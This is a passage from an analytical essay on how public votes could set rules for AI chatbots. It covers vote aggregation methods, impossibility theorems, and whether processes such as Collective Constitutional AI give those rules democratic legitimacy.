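The method organisers use to combine people's votes can decide the result. Suppose rule P requires a chatbot to give a verdict on police funding when the evidence favours one side, and rule Q requires it to describe the main positions without a verdict. Only one can be adopted. Group A makes up 60% of participants and group B 40%. Support for P is 90% in A and 20% in B, and support for Q is 60% in both.

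| Method | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's votes | 62% | 60% | P |
| Multiply the two groups' support | 0.18 | 0.36 | Q |
| Multiply after splitting A into three like-minded groups | 0.15 | 0.13 | P |

People hold the same views in each of these rows. A simple count treats every person equally, so a large majority in A can outweigh B's opposition. Multiplying treats the groups equally, whatever their size. If groups of these sizes support a rule at the same rate, one extra vote from B raises the score 1.5 times as much as one extra vote from A.

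Huang and colleagues multiplied to protect smaller groups from the tyranny of the majority. This is a good reason if a rule that most of B rejects would make the chatbot useless to them, but a less convincing one if they would merely find the rule annoying. Whether to multiply depends on how important it is for a chatbot's rules to be acceptable across political divides. Maximum equal approval rests on the same value judgment, which can't be made from the votes alone.

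Multiplying also makes the result depend on how the software draws the groups. If it splits A into three equal groups that feel the same about P and Q but differ on some other statement, P wins again, because A's opinion now enters the calculation three times. The group-aware method was designed to protect minorities, but here it strengthens the majority. Somebody has to choose the number of groups, and that choice can change the constitution.

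Organisers could also aim for proportionality instead of consensus. If there were room for ten rules, they could let A's members choose six and B's members choose four. Each group would then get some rules it strongly wanted, including rules the other group disliked. Multiplying, by contrast, tends to produce rules that neither group minds very much.

Social choice theory, the study of methods for combining people's preferences, makes such choices explicit. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose using it throughout AI development. They treat the selection of training data or objectives as a problem of collective choice, like an election with several winners, and judge each voting method by the formal conditions it meets. One could require, for example, that splitting a like-minded group never changes the outcome, a condition that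 the simple count meets but the product doesn't.

This theory includes Arrow's theorem, which covers methods of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such method can simultaneously handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The theorem would apply if OpenAI tried to combine its participants' rankings of four responses into one, but it doesn't apply directly to Polis, where people vote on each statement separately.

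However, voting on each rule separately can produce a set of rules that no answer can follow. Suppose participants vote on three rules for a 150-word answer about police funding: include every significant view, explain each view in full, and give the main facts about the budget. An answer that short can follow any two of these rules but not all three. If a different third of the participants rejects each rule and accepts the other two, each participant wants something possible, but all three rules pass with two-thirds of the vote and the constitution is impossible to follow. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this kind of inconsistency can arise not only under majority voting but under any method that settles every question, treats voters alike, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

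A higher threshold prevents some conflicts between approved rules. If three rules can't all be followed, and each voter rejects at least one, their average support can't exceed two-thirds, so a threshold of 85% would exclude at least one of them. But seven rules that conflict only when taken together could each have the support of six in seven voters, about 86%, and all pass. A constitution with 95 ideas could easily contain such conflicts. Huang and colleagues selected each principle independently and left the model to handle the trade-offs, which they say will need much more human attention in practice.

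Impossibility results apply equally to a public vote and to a committee of employees who combine their own preferences, so they are not a reason to choose the committee. They do mean that "the public decided" is never a complete account of how a rule was chosen. The organisers should say which method they will use and why, preferably before they see the votes, and later report whether another reasonable method would have changed the result.

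### Do these processes give a standard legitimacy?

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had an equal chance to vote and propose rules, so the result has a better claim to represent the public than a list written by employees. But the organisers decided who counted as the public, what people voted on, which statements stayed and how to combine the votes. Dai (2026) argues in *Who is the public?* that people have important things to say about their experiences with AI and that decision-makers don't usually listen. A process limited to people who already follow AI news will miss some of those experiences, such as a job applicant's being screened out by a model without ever learning of it.

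According to Steingrüber and Baum, the philosophers Schuster and Kilov argue that none of the procedures behind current proposals for democratic alignment is democratic. They examine the crowdsourcing of moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI. Rating two answers for pay, for example, is very different from voting on the rule that the ratings will produce.

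Steingrüber and Baum reply that all three are techniques for getting a model to follow a standard, not procedures for choosing one. A parliament or a panel of philosophers could write a model's constitution, and engineers would train the model on it in the same way, so the techniques are compatible with both democratic control and rule by experts. I think this reply is correct, but it shows only that a democratic process is possible. Whether a particular process is democratic depends on how people set the agenda and vote before training, and on what the company does with the result afterwards.

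Existing processes are weakest at that last step. Caputo (2026) observes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully incorporated the results of its process. The instructions for Collective Constitutional AI told participants that their rules would directly instruct "our AI chatbot", which would be widely used, but the organisers then trained a small experimental model. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but employees remained in charge of that document, as they are of its successor. OpenAI also chose which amendments to accept, and it expects to accept fewer for rules with higher authority.

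Companies can have good reasons for rejecting a proposal, since the participants might have missed a danger or asked for something illegal. The organisers of both processes were also fairly modest about their results. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public, and OpenAI lists legitimacy among its study's limitations, partly because people may find the automated steps hard to understand. But if a company can reject any result it dislikes, the public is only giving it advice, which can improve a standard but doesn't give the company any more right to impose it.

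The principles are vague, which adds to the company's power. Caputo compares a model to a judge, who has to apply general rules to cases that the lawmakers didn't foresee. If the public votes for objectivity, the company still in effect appoints the judge, because it trains the model that applies that principle to an answer about the police.

### What binding force, repetition and independent organisers would add

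A company could announce a threshold and limits in advance, and promise to adopt any rule within those limits that passes the threshold. Participants would then have power over the outcome instead of being consulted for show. The default response to political questions would be a good place to start, because a mistake there is easier to reverse than a mistake about weapons. A company that found full commitment too risky could promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejected a result, as Abiri would require. That would be weaker, but critics could check whether the company mostly rejected rules that were bad for business.

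When a process is binding, its flaws matter more, which is one reason to repeat it. With 1,000 participants, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A second sample could easily put Q ahead of P even in a simple count. People also learn what a rule does only after living with it. Participants who voted for objectivity might change their minds if the chatbot started refusing to discuss the police budget at all, and repeating the process would let them amend the rule. It would also give the losing side another chance, which makes it more reasonable to ask them to accept the result for now.

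Repeating the process would also let participants do more than vote. In Anthropic's process, which it describes as online deliberation, people voted on one another's statements on Polis but did not discuss them. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion and examples of how a model would behave under each rule. Participants in a later round could read a model's real answers about police funding, hear from people on both sides, and then decide whether "unbiased" should mean giving each side equal space or something else.

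If independent organisers ran the process, the company whose power is at stake would no longer control the questions, the sample, the moderation or the counting. The first process had some independence because the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, though it designed the study jointly with Anthropic. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further, calling for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her subject is how fast AI should develop, but a similar assembly could set rules for how models answer political questions.

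Somebody would still have to choose the organisers. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to settle such preliminary questions too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, but somebody would have to appoint that council. Independence still has value despite this regress. Courts and electoral commissions also exist because of earlier decisions that not everyone approved, and people still have good reason to prefer that an electoral commission, rather than a candidate, counts the votes.

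Independent organisers would also need access to the model. Anthropic doubts that its researchers could have trained the public's model without close help from the people who invented Constitutional AI. An outside body would therefore probably have to leave the training to the company, but it could test the finished model against the rules people had voted for. Without such tests, a vote could determine the text of a constitution without changing the chatbot's answers about the police.
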